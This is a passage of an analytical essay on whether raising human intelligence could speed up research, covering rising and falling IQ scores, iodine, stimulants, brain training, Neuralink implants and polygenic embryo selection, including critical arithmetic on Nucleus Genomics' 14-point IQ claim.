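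The cause must therefore be something that changed between the brothers' childhoods or between their tests. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019) leave the cause open in a later summary, *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*. Changes in schools, leisure or health could explain the pattern. So could the test itself, because brothers took it in different years, and a test that was going out of date would produce the same pattern.

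*Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that the decline in Norwegian scores was sharp in arithmetic and vocabulary. Storsve and colleagues suggest that young men now rely on digital tools for calculation and that the vocabulary test contains dated words. A recent study of the Norwegian armed forces similarly attributes the changes to shifts in how the test works and to people's abilities becoming more specialised. If so, the scores may overstate both the ability these men have lost and the ability their fathers' generation gained.

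### General ability or particular skills

If test scores rose because general cognitive ability (*g*) improved, people should have become better at almost every kind of mental work, including invention. If particular skills improved, such as spotting patterns in abstract shapes, they would help in some fields and not in others. If people only became better at taking tests, the higher scores would not help with invention.

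Researchers often ask whether scores rose most on the tests that reflect *g* most strongly, and their answers conflict. Pietschnig and Voracek list one study that found such a link, two that found none and two in which scores rose least on the tests closest to *g*. Their own results also count against a link, but only if crystallised tests are the best measure of *g* and fluid tests the worst. Many psychologists would reverse that ranking because they consider abstract reasoning puzzles, which are fluid tests, a particularly good measure of *g*.

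Changing test-taking habits explain part of the rise. On multiple-choice tests, people who guess score better than people who leave hard questions blank, and there is good evidence that guessing has become more common. But scores were already rising before such tests were widely used, and they also rose where guessing helps little, such as on questions about general knowledge.

Schooling seems to build particular skills rather than general ability, or *g*. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not settle whether it also raises *g*, because most of the studies they pooled reported separate tests and did not estimate it. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* examined this question directly in Scots who took tests at 11 and again at about 70. More education was associated with higher scores on certain tests in old age, but not with higher *g*. Iodine and lead affect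 the developing brain itself, so they are more likely to change general ability, though an Army assignment cannot show that they do.

Particular skills can still be valuable. An engineer who reads diagrams easily will design circuits better, whether or not their *g* has changed. But if only particular skills have improved, it would be a mistake to apply findings about naturally high scorers to people whose scores have been raised. Bostrom (2008), in *Smart Policy*, cites an estimate that one more IQ point is associated with 2.1 per cent more income for men and 3.6 per cent more for women. That estimate was meant to put a monetary value on the harm done by lead. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no study that tested whether the points gained through schooling bring benefits of their own.

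### Why better scores did not make research more productive

Measured ability rose by about two standard deviations while research productivity in the US economy fell 41-fold. These figures are compatible with better minds helping invention.

Suppose the rise in scores had doubled what each researcher could do. Bloom and colleagues calculated research effort from spending and wages, so they would largely have missed this improvement. With it included, effort would have grown 46-fold since the 1930s instead of 23-fold. By their estimate for the US economy, doubling research effort raises the level of technology by about 25 per cent in the long run. Spread over 85 years, that is about a quarter of a percentage point of growth a year. A slowdown with other causes could completely hide a contribution of that size.

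Three explanations therefore fit the national figures equally well. The gains may have been in skills that matter little for invention. They may have been useful but offset only part of the growing difficulty of research. Or a lack of experiments, equipment or markets for new products may have limited progress more than a lack of mental ability did.

Some writers have looked for signs of greater ability outside the tests. Pietschnig and Voracek mention that top chess players have become younger and that patents and scientific papers have multiplied. Neither is strong evidence, because chess players have better training than they used to, and a much larger research workforce would produce more papers even if nobody had become cleverer.

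It also matters who gained, because inventors are unusual people and the average score can rise without producing more of them. In Denmark, for example, the gains between the 1950s and 1980s were largest among low scorers, possibly because schools focused on weaker pupils.

Researchers could use the iodine records to test this. If iodine raised everyone's score in the high-goitre districts by 15 points, from an average of 85 to 100, the share scoring above 130 would have grown about 17-fold, from 0.13 to 2.3 per cent. Researchers could count the patents of men born in these districts before and after 1924, and compare the counts with those for men from districts that never lacked iodine. If patents did not jump, either the gain did not reach the most able or high scores matter less for invention than people assume.

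A jump would show that the gain was useful to those who received it, but not that the country invented more, because these men might have taken laboratory jobs that would otherwise have gone to others. To find out whether minds were scarce, researchers could compare fields. Mathematicians need little equipment, while drug developers depend on long and expensive trials. If a lack of other inputs held better minds back, those minds should have made more difference in mathematics than in drug development.

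The Norwegian decline allows a similar check. Men born between 1976 and 1991 are now 35 to 50, which is prime age for research. If their lower scores reflect a real loss of ability, the researchers among them should be doing less well than slightly older colleagues did at the same age. National growth figures would not show this, because Norway uses technology from all over the world.

The closest evidence so far concerns income. In *When It Rains It Pours*, Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues compared Americans born before and after iodised salt arrived, in states with more and less iodine deficiency. Income rose by 11 per cent where iodine had been scarce, mostly because young women did better. Some of this gain may have come from better health, and very few of these women would have had the chance to become inventors.

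### Where there is still room to gain

Rich countries have already gained most of the benefit from iodine, basic schooling and the removal of lead from petrol, but much remains to be done elsewhere. In 2013, Feyrer and colleagues cited estimates that 1.88 billion people, including 241 million school-age children, were getting too little iodine, and that nearly 50 million had some degree of mental impairment as a result. Progress can be fast and cheap. China raised the share of its salt that was iodised from 30 to 96 per cent in ten years, and a panel of economists estimated in 2008 that iron and iodine supplements return about nine times what they cost.

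Bostrom also suggested finding the best mix of nutrients for infant formula and requiring manufacturers to use it, which might help in rich countries too.

Such measures would probably help invention mainly by increasing the number of capable researchers. That increase depends on schools, universities and jobs as well as nutrition, because a healthy child who leaves school at 12 is unlikely to become a researcher. A child whose mother gets enough iodine today will not start a research career for about 25 years. Once the deficiency is gone, more iodine brings no further gain.

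## Drugs, brain training and implants in healthy adults

Iodine helps the developing brain, so any benefit to research comes decades later. Drugs, training programmes and implants could in principle help people who are doing research now. Bostrom imagines a pill that would make every scientist 1 per cent better, and some prescription drugs are already reputed to do at least that much.

### What stimulants do to test scores

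Most of the research concerns three drugs. Modafinil keeps people awake, and doctors prescribe it for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, treats attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). American doctors prescribe d-amphetamine for both narcolepsy and ADHD. All three drugs act on dopamine and noradrenaline, chemical messengers in the brain that affect motivation and alertness.

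Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 studies in which healthy, well-rested people took a drug or a placebo and then did laboratory tests. They expressed each effect as a standardised mean difference,

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{drug}} - \bar{x}_{\text{placebo}}}{s},$$

where the two $\bar{x}$ terms are average scores and $s$ is the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one. Bold figures in the table are statistically significant, which means that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in 20.

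| Mental function | Modafinil | Methylphenidate | D-amphetamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions together | **0.12** | **0.21** | 0.21 |
| Recalling information | 0.09 | **0.43** | −0.10 |
| Sustaining attention | −0.13 | **0.42** | 1.08 |
| Holding back an automatic response | 0.27 | **0.27** | 0.21 |
| Updating what is in working memory | **0.28** | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Remembering locations for a short time | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
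| Switching between tasks | −0.02 | 0.02 | one study only |
| Picking out relevant information | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.98 |

Methylphenidate has the best record. Its effect on recall would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 67th. The result holds when any single study is removed, though only four studies measured it. Modafinil's effect on updating is less certain because it depends on which studies are included.

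Roberts and colleagues concluded that d-amphetamine does not improve cognition and that researchers can probably stop investigating it as an enhancer. Their figures don't quite support this. The drug's average effect was the same as methylphenidate's, but results varied so much between studies that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.06 to 0.47. The modafinil data are more informative and suggest that the overall effect is too small to matter much.

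The true effects may be smaller still, because 22 relevant papers lacked usable figures and many of them reported no benefit. On the scale of an IQ test, an effect of 0.21 would be about 3 points, but even that overstates the benefit, because these tests cover narrow functions and the gain probably disappears when the drug wears off. Setionago (2025), in *Study*, describes a newer experiment with a similar result, in which a low dose of methylphenidate made healthy adults more accurate on certain memory tasks without improving their cognition overall.

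### More effort, less method

Remembering a list of words is a long way from designing something. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, used a task that is closer to design, the knapsack problem. A person sees a set of items, each with a weight and a value, and has to fill a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable combination. In symbols, the task is to maximise

$$\sum_i v_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i x_i \le C,$$

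where $v_i$ and $w_i$ are the value and weight of item $i$, $C$ is the capacity of the bag, and $x_i$ is 1 if the item goes in and 0 if it stays out. Twenty items allow just over a million combinations. As in the harder version of Ashby's thousand-part design, the person cannot settle each item separately, because everything that goes in leaves less room for the rest. On easy puzzles it is enough to take the items with the most value per unit of weight first. On harder ones that rule goes wrong unless the person has already put certain other items in.

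Forty people aged 18 to 35 attempted eight such puzzles, twice each, in four sessions at least a week apart. In each session they took a different one of the three drugs or a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which. Participants found the best combination about half the time. The drugs did not significantly change that share, but the average value of the chosen combinations fell slightly.

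People on methylphenidate and d-amphetamine tried harder. They moved items in and out of the bag six or seven more times per puzzle, and on methylphenidate they spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as on the hardest ones under placebo. But each move added less value. Their first full bag also had fewer items in common with the best one, which suggests that they were searching more randomly.

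The better solvers lost the most on the drugs. People who gained more value per move than average on placebo tended to gain less than average on a drug, while weaker solvers tended to gain more than average. The correlation between gains on placebo and gains on the drug was −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for d-amphetamine. The evidence is not conclusive, since it comes from forty people on a single, fairly high dose, and the loss in final value was small. But if discoveries depend heavily on the most able people, a drug that brings everyone closer to the average is the wrong one for research.

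Brain scans point to a reason. Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, compared which brain regions became active together in 337 children who had taken a stimulant that morning and about 5,500 who had not. The groups differed in regions linked to wakefulness and reward, and the pattern resembled the difference between children who slept more and those who slept less. The networks that direct attention looked the same in both groups. The study did not randomly assign children to take a stimulant, but the same main changes appeared in five healthy adults scanned on and off methylphenidate.

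On this account, stimulants make people more awake and make a task feel more worth doing, which helps when they are tired or bored. An earlier review that Roberts and colleagues cite found that modafinil helped more when people were short of sleep. This account would also explain why users overrate the drugs. Kay and colleagues note that strong performers often gain nothing or do worse on stimulants, yet believe they have improved.

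A rested researcher might still get more done over a year by using a drug to work longer hours. The pooled studies cannot show whether this happens, because they tested people only after a first or single dose. Methylphenidate carries a high risk of abuse, and an overdose can cause paranoia and seizures. Modafinil is safer in both respects, but its measured benefits are smaller.

### Brain training

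Brain-training games have people practise short tasks, such as remembering a growing series of positions, in the hope of improving the underlying abilities. The Psychonomic Society's *Working memory workout* uses weight training to explain how the gains might carry over to other tasks. Near transfer is when bench presses help someone do more push-ups, a similar exercise, and far transfer is when they help someone throw a football. An engineer who plays memory games to design better circuits needs far transfer.

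Scientists have disagreed publicly about whether brain training helps with anything beyond the tasks practised. In 2014 more than 70 of them signed a letter saying there was no sound scientific basis for using brain games to prevent or reverse mental decline, and 133 scientists and therapists replied that some kinds of training did help in everyday life. Simons, Boot and colleagues (2016), in *Do “Brain-Training” Programs Work?*, then examined the published studies that leading companies cited to support their products. They found plenty of evidence that people improve at the tasks they practise, less evidence of improvement on similar tasks, and little evidence of improvement on very different tasks or in daily life.

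None of the studies met all the standards the reviewers thought necessary. A common fault, according to the University of Illinois' *Researchers* (2016), was a comparison group that differed from the trained group in too many ways. People who know they are training their brains may expect to do better and may try harder on the final test, whether or not the training worked. In 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission charged Lumos Labs, which makes the Lumosity games, with deceptive advertising, and the company paid $2 million to settle.

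A separate analysis, *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016), pooled 145 comparisons from 87 publications on working memory training alone and found that it did not improve performance on intelligence tests. Working memory had seemed a promising target because people with good working memory also tend to do well on these tests.

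The case for brain training relies on the correlation between test scores and success at school and work. But practising what the tests measure can raise a score without changing the ability that made the score a good predictor, so a higher score may not bring more success. The same effect is one explanation for the century of rising test results. This problem doesn't apply to learning a particular skill, which Simons and colleagues left out of their review. Nobody doubts that studying mathematics makes people better at mathematics.

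### Why a working brain is hard to improve

The brain makes up about 2 per cent of a person's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest. Nerve cells use much of that energy to reset themselves after sending a signal. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 that the energy supply severely limits how many cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, can be highly active at once, possibly to fewer than 1 in 100. Making many more cells fire would take much more energy, and the extra signals might not mean anything.

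Wiring takes up space. A brain with $n$ cells has $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs, so doubling the number of cells roughly quadruples the number of connections needed to link them all. Real brains link only a tiny fraction of the pairs. Signals also take longer to cross a bigger brain. Thicker nerve fibres carry signals faster, but in fibres with an insulating sheath, speed rises roughly in proportion to the diameter while volume rises with its square, so doubling the speed takes about four times the space.

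Mammals have partly overcome the problem. Their brain volume has grown several-thousandfold over their evolution, but the rhythms of brain activity have stayed much the same. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* describes a proposal by Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer that a small number of thick, fast fibres make up for the longer distances.

Thinner fibres would save space, but they are less reliable. A fibre carries a signal by opening channels in its membrane, and these channels also open at random. In a fibre much thinner than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, one stray opening can set off a false signal. The brain can reduce this noise by averaging over many cells, but averaging $n$ independent signals reduces it only by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Halving the noise therefore takes four times as many cells, which need their own energy and wiring.

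A pill changes the amounts of certain chemicals but cannot rearrange any of this. Roberts and colleagues mention evidence that people perform best at a certain level of dopamine and noradrenaline, and worse above or below it. People with ADHD seem to start below that level, so a stimulant can move them towards it. A healthy person who is already near it may overshoot, which would fit the losses among Bowman's better solvers.

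Electrical stimulation through the scalp can also improve one mental function while impairing another. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh in which people learned to work with numbers while a weak current passed through part of the brain. Stimulating one area made them learn faster but left the new knowledge less automatic. Stimulating a different area had the opposite effect.

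### If a change is so good, why haven't people evolved it?

Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg turned this kind of difficulty into a general test in "The Wisdom of Nature" (2009). They called it the evolutionary optimality challenge. Anyone who proposes to enhance the human body should be able to say why people have not already evolved to be that way. They accepted three kinds of answer:

- **Conditions have changed.** A brain that burned 10 per cent more energy would have been dangerous in a famine. It would cost very little to someone with a supermarket nearby.
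- **People value things that do not spread genes.** Contraception reduces the number of descendants, so natural selection would tend to work against it, but many people are better off with it.
- **Natural selection could not get there.** The appendix can become fatally infected, but a slightly smaller one may be easier to block and so more likely to become infected. If so, selection cannot shrink it away in small steps, while a surgeon can simply remove it.

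Stimulants pass the test fairly easily as a way of staying awake, because electric light and night shifts have made alertness at three in the morning more useful than it used to be. A claim that a drug improved reasoning with no drawbacks, just by raising dopamine, would be more suspect. Mutations can raise dopamine too, so if that were all it took, natural selection would probably have raised it already.

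The test only screens proposals, though, so one can pass and still fail in practice. Nor does the test imply that the average brain is as good as a brain can be. Some people are far more able than average without any obvious disadvantage. Part of the difference may come from mildly harmful genetic variants that selection has not yet removed, which is one reason people are interested in selecting embryos and editing genes.

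Implants easily meet the challenge because no series of mutations could produce a silicon chip with a radio in it, but that does not make them useful to a healthy person.

### How an implant reads signals

A brain-computer interface links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. The most precise interfaces use electrodes inside the brain. Nerve cells signal in electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second, and an electrode within about a tenth of a millimetre of a cell can detect its pulses.

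Neuralink, the company that Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, sets its implant into the skull. A surgical robot inserts flexible threads carrying the electrodes into areas that control the hands and arms. Cells there fire at different rates depending on the movement that a person is attempting. To set up the system, the person watches a cursor move and tries to move a hand along with it, even if the hand is paralysed. Software then learns how the firing relates to the movement. In its simplest form the rule is

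$$\hat{v} = Wr + b,$$

where $r$ is the list of firing rates, $\hat{v}$ is the estimated speed and direction of the cursor, and $W$ and $b$ are numbers that the software adjusts until its estimates match what the person was trying to do. From then on the person controls the cursor and can correct it by watching it.

The electrodes record a few hundred or a few thousand of the brain's billions of cells, in a region involved in movement, and the system works because the person is deliberately trying to do something. That makes it much narrower than reading thoughts.

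### Human trials in late 2026

In late 2026, Neuralink announced that more than 30 people had taken part in its work and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a pivotal trial, in which a company gathers evidence to support an application to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company did not give the trial's size or length. The implant is still experimental, and people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, may be eligible for the trial.

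Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a dossier based on the company's own announcements, gives results from January 2026, when there were 21 participants. The company measures cursor control in bits per second. If a screen shows 1,024 squares and a person must click a particular one, each correct click conveys 10 bits. Able-bodied people using a mouse average 8 to 10 bits a second. Several participants reached that range, and one passed 10 in his first week. Others typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements that stood for letters.

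The best-known complication happened to the first participant, Noland Arbaugh, when some of the threads in his brain pulled back. Neuralink made changes and reported that the signal then improved in 18 of the next 20 participants. It also said it had recorded no serious harm from the device. These are the company's own figures, and its fastest users may not be typical.

University researchers have published more detail on speech. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a woman with ALS produced text at 62 words a minute by trying to speak. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the system got about a quarter of the words wrong. Neuralink has since started its own speech trial.

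Other implants are meant to improve memory. In 2018, Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues worked with 25 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. When software detected brain activity that usually meant a word would be forgotten, it stimulated the side of the brain. This increased the number of words patients recalled by about 15 per cent. In the same year, Robert Hampson and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus, a region essential to memory, with patterns modelled on each patient's own activity, and reported a 37 per cent improvement on a short-term memory task. Epilepsy often damages memory, so neither study shows what stimulation would do for someone whose memory works well.

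Communicating at 40 words a minute can transform life for someone who cannot move or speak, but a healthy person can already type that fast without brain surgery. Even so, Neuralink has long described a larger aim of raising the bandwidth between people and machines until people reach a kind of symbiosis with AI. *The Merge*, by Vance, likewise describes Musk's expectation that humans and machines will become one. Facebook announced a plan in 2017 for fast typing directly from the brain, but dropped it in 2021.

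### Whether a faster connection would speed up thought

Zheng and Meister's estimate that people act at roughly 10 bits a second casts doubt on the case for implants in healthy people, which assumes that the body is too slow to express thoughts as fast as the brain produces them. If deliberate thought produces choices at about that rate, a direct connection to the brain would not make people much faster.

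Converting words into bits shows how little room for improvement there may be. English text carries very roughly 1 bit per letter, because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before. At 5 letters a word, dividing words per minute by 12 gives bits per second.

| Activity | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing by imagined finger movements | 40 | 3 |
| Attempted speech through an implant | 62 | 5 |
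| Fast typing on a keyboard | 120 | 10 |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 | 13 |
| Silent reading | 240 | 20 |

Zheng and Meister joke that typing through a Neuralink implant with a huge number of channels might eventually be as fast as talking on the phone. Talking is already faster than most typing, and people still pause to think of what to say.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* uses a Rubik's cube to explain how a brain with billions of cells can choose so slowly. A practised solver decides which face to turn only a few times a second. Each turn also takes precise work by dozens of muscles, guided by touch and sight, but the spinal cord and well-learned routines handle most of that, and the measure counts only the decisions. An implant could carry out those decisions faster and more reliably, but the solver would still have to make them.

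The most direct of several replies is that every measurement so far comes from people using their hands, mouths and eyes, so plans may form much faster in the head than the body can carry them out. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* treats this as an open empirical question but gives reasons to doubt it. Brains have always evolved together with bodies, so a stream of intentions far faster than muscles could act on would have brought little benefit. Active choices and inner speech also seem to depend on attention and working memory, which handle very little at a time.

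Tests on healthy volunteers could settle whether thought is limited to about 10 bits a second. If volunteers learned to control a computer through an implant at 50 or 100 bits a second, on a task where each bit was a real choice, the estimate would be wrong as a limit on thought. Neuralink's results don't settle the question, because its participants have reached about the speed of someone using a computer mouse, which both sides would expect.

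A better reply is that a computer could use signals the person never chooses to send. With enough electrodes, an implant might detect surprise, fatigue, or the moment when someone notices a mistake. Design software could then undo the last step before the engineer had worked out what was wrong. The machine would get more information without the engineer having to make choices any faster.

A brain signal for a word does not show that the person means to say it. The word may be active because they are about to say it, have just read it, or have decided against saying it. The person therefore has to confirm the machine's guess. Confirming takes less information than composing, since a yes or no takes 1 bit and a 20-word sentence takes about 100. But software can also offer guesses to someone using a keyboard, so much of this gain does not require an implant.

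According to Ashby's argument about selection, a person who directs a powerful machine at 10 bits a second may still achieve a great deal. This is a good reason to build better machines for people to direct, but it does little to justify speeding up the connection between person and machine.

Implants would improve input even less. The optic nerves already carry millions of bits a second, and reading uses about 20. Readers are slowed down by having to understand the text, and a faster connection to the brain would not do that for them. An implant also could not easily install a skill. A pianist's skill depends on her own hands, hearing and years of correcting errors, so a pattern of activity copied from her brain would not fit a beginner's body. Stimulation might help the beginner learn faster. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* leaves open whether facts or abstract ideas could ever be written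 directly into the brain.

For research, the possible gain also depends on how much time people lose to typing and clicking. If that takes up a share $s$ of the working day and an implant makes it $k$ times faster, work as a whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - s + s/k}.$$

Suppose a scientist spends a tenth of the day entering text and commands. An implant that made this ten times faster would speed up the work by about 10 per cent, and one that made it instantaneous by about 11 per cent. A 10 per cent gain for every scientist would be worth having, and it is far more than any drug has been shown to provide. But the gain would come only once, and every scientist would need brain surgery to get it.

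## Embryo selection for intelligence

Embryo selection takes place before a brain has formed, whereas drugs and implants have to improve one that has already grown. In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs in the laboratory and often ends up with more embryos than the couple wants to use, so someone has to choose which one to transfer to the womb. Clinics have long graded embryos by how healthy they look, and many also test for single-gene diseases. A few companies now offer to rank a couple's embryos by predicted intelligence.

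Embryo selection does not alter DNA, so the parents get a child they could have had by chance. This limits both the danger and the possible gain.

### Adding up thousands of small effects

Intelligence has no master gene. Thousands of common genetic variants each make a tiny difference, and a polygenic score adds up the estimates:

$$\text{score} = \sum_j b_j x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the number of copies of variant $j$ that an embryo carries (0, 1 or 2) and $b_j$ is the estimated effect of one copy. If each copy is associated with an extra 0.05 IQ points, two copies add 0.1 points to the embryo's score. The estimates come from studies that use the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people and analyze one variant at a time.

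The score can include variants that have no effect on the brain. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so such a variant will also correlate with higher test results if it usually sits next to one that raises them. This does little to make the ranking of embryos less accurate, because the two variants are normally inherited together.

Social causes are a bigger problem. A variant may happen to be more common in a region with good schools. Or it may make parents read to their children more, which would help even children who did not inherit it. In both cases the variant helps predict who does well in a large population, but it cannot help a couple choose between their own embryos, which would have the same parents and schools.

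The fair test is therefore to compare siblings, as the Norwegian study of falling scores did. If the sibling with the higher polygenic score also tends to do better on intelligence tests, inherited DNA is the likely reason. *Nucleus Genomics faces criticism as it and other firms promise embryo optimization* (2025) quotes a warning that companies will greatly overestimate their results unless they check scores within families. According to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical post on the genetics blog The Infinitesimal, accuracy within families drops slightly for most traits but often substantially for cognitive and behavioural ones.

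Siblings also differ less than strangers do. If couples pair at random, the variance of a polygenic score among one couple's embryos is half the variance in the population, so the standard deviation is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. If people with similar genes tend to have children together, the standard deviation among a couple's embryos is an even smaller fraction of the population's.

### How much the best embryo gains

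Suppose a couple has $n$ embryos and any of them would lead to a birth. Picking the one with the highest score, instead of picking at random, brings an expected gain in IQ points of

$$\text{gain} = E_n \times r \times \frac{15}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

$E_n$ is the average of the largest of $n$ random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. $r$ is the correlation between the score and ability, estimated from siblings. The 15 converts the result to IQ points, and the $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for the narrower spread within a family.

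Nucleus Genomics, an American company that sells embryo rankings, puts the squared correlation for its intelligence score at about 0.19, so $r$ is about 0.44. The best of five embryos would then gain $1.16 \times 0.44 \times 10.6$, or about 5.4 points, and the best of ten about 7.1.

Earlier estimates were much lower. In 2019 Karavani and colleagues calculated in *Cell* that selection would gain about 2.5 points with five embryos and 3 with ten, according to Freedom Bunker. The five-embryo figure implies a squared correlation of about 0.04. Nucleus therefore claims to explain nearly five times as much of the variation, but this only doubles the gain, because the gain is proportional to $r$, not $r^2$.

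Estimates differ on how much of the variation in intelligence test scores a genetic score could eventually explain. The Infinitesimal took its ceiling of 14 per cent from a large study of siblings. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on data from 2016 and 2017, estimated that common genetic variants could explain at least 33 per cent. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in a 2014 paper on embryo selection, assumed a spread between embryos that corresponds to explaining 50 per cent.

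| Squared correlation | Basis | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Implied by Karavani and colleagues | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.14 | Ceiling in The Infinitesimal | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| 0.19 | Nucleus's claim | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| 0.33 | All common variants, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| 0.50 | Assumed by Shulman and Bostrom | 8.7 | 11.5 |

These are averages over many families, and chance still matters more than selection in any one of them. Suppose siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, which is roughly what researchers usually find. With a squared correlation of 0.19, the top-ranked embryo of ten would be the most intelligent only about a quarter of the time, compared with a tenth for a random pick. About a quarter of the chosen children would score below their family's average. For comparison, The Infinitesimal notes that when one person takes an IQ test twice, 30 days apart,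 the scores differ by an average of 8 points.

Each additional embryo adds less to the gain. At the accuracy Nucleus claims, choosing among a hundred embryos would gain 11.6 IQ points, and choosing among a thousand would gain about 15. Even ten embryos is optimistic for most couples, particularly older ones, who produce fewer usable eggs.

The formula also assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a child, but many transfers fail. If half fail, couples often end up with their second or third choice, and the expected gain falls from 5.4 to about 3 points with five embryos, and from 7.1 to about 5.2 with ten.

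### Whether the newer scores are really that good

A claim of 19 per cent seems to contradict a ceiling of 14 per cent, mostly because researchers handle errors in the tests differently.

In 2026, researchers who build an intelligence score for a company that sells it published a test of the score on 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, which has collected DNA and health records from about half a million British volunteers. Among people in general, the correlation between the score and a reasoning test was 0.41. Between siblings it was 0.36, about an eighth lower. In 736 pairs of American siblings aged 9 and 10, the correlation fell only from 0.38 to 0.36.

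The British test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes. People who take it twice get noticeably different results, and the correlation between the two attempts is only about 0.61. A perfect predictor of ability would therefore still predict this test badly. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the test's reliability:

$$r_{\text{ability}} = \frac{r_{\text{test}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}}} = \frac{0.355}{\sqrt{0.607}} \approx 0.46$$

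The share of variation explained rises from about 13 per cent to about 21. Nucleus makes a similar adjustment to reach its 19 per cent. If the tests behind The Infinitesimal's ceiling were equally unreliable, the same correction would raise that ceiling from 14 to about 23 per cent, which is above Nucleus's figure.

The correction is appropriate because parents who choose an embryo are selecting for ability, not for luck on one short test. It assumes that whatever stays the same from one sitting to the next is general ability (*g*), though part of it could be a particular knack for verbal and numerical puzzles. But the researchers also analysed people who had taken several different tests, treating *g* as what the results had in common, and found a correlation of about 0.44 within families in both countries. At that correlation, selecting from ten embryos would produce a gain of about 7 points.

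Outsiders cannot rebuild the score, which is a harder problem. The researchers kept secret how they made it because their company sells the product, and one of the journal's three reviewers recommended rejecting the work because of this secrecy. The researchers ran a similar check on a score made from published data. It supports their finding that most of the predictive power remains within families, but doesn't confirm how accurate the commercial score is.

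The score was trained mostly on people of European descent, and it also works less well for people of other ancestries. Part of the reason is that the harmless neighbours in the score sit next to different variants in different populations. In the American children, the score kept about 66 per cent of its effect in African Americans and 59 per cent in East Asian Americans, although the East Asian figure comes from only 136 children. If accuracy within families drops by as much, an African American couple with ten embryos would gain about 4.7 points instead of 7.1.

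### Nucleus and its 14 points

Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* dates the launch of the company's embryo service to June 2025. Nucleus then advertised in the New York subway with the slogan "Have your best baby" and the claim "IQ is 50% genetic". The claim means that genetic differences account for about half of the variation in IQ among people in a population, not that parents can control half of a child's intelligence or that anyone can yet predict the genetic half of that variation from DNA.

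In September 2026 the company announced a set of models called Vitruvian. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, wrote that the intelligence model "can optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points - nearly a standard deviation". According to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026), the set has 35 models, which also cover height, eye colour, baldness and diseases such as schizophrenia and type 2 diabetes.

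The 14 points are the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Without selection, the expected result is an average embryo, so the gain from selection is the gap between the highest-scoring embryo and the average, which is half as large. The company's technical document also gives this smaller figure. Radar Digital puts the gain at about 7.2 points with ten embryos, close to the formula's result. With five embryos, the gap between highest and lowest is 10.8 points and the gain is about 5.

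Sadeghi also said that the company had trained its models on more than a million people. Freedom Bunker notes that, according to the company's document, the intelligence score was trained on data from about 500,000. The tests on some 40,000 siblings are better evidence than most embryo advertising has offered, but those siblings were adults who had not been selected as embryos. Nobody has followed children chosen with the product, the oldest of whom can only be babies.

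The National Advertising Division (NAD), which runs the American advertising industry's self-regulation, had ruled on Nucleus's marketing a week before the announcement. Freedom Bunker reports that NAD found Nucleus had not shown it could reliably tell which of several embryos would have the highest IQ, and recommended that the company change or drop several claims. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) lists disease risk, height and eye colour among the other claims at issue. Nucleus said it would appeal.

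The ruling came before the 14-point claim, so it does not settle it. The ruling is also compatible with the gain formula. A score that picks the most intelligent of ten embryos a quarter of the time cannot identify the best embryo accurately, but it can raise average intelligence across thousands of families.

Doctors have objected more broadly. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called polygenic embryo screening "a nascent and unproven technology that should not be used clinically at this time". It added that selecting for traits such as height and intelligence falls outside reproductive medicine. In Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*, the bioethicists Art Caplan and James Tabery objected to the company's phrase "genetic optimization" because the $5,999 service only selects among existing embryos and does not improve them.

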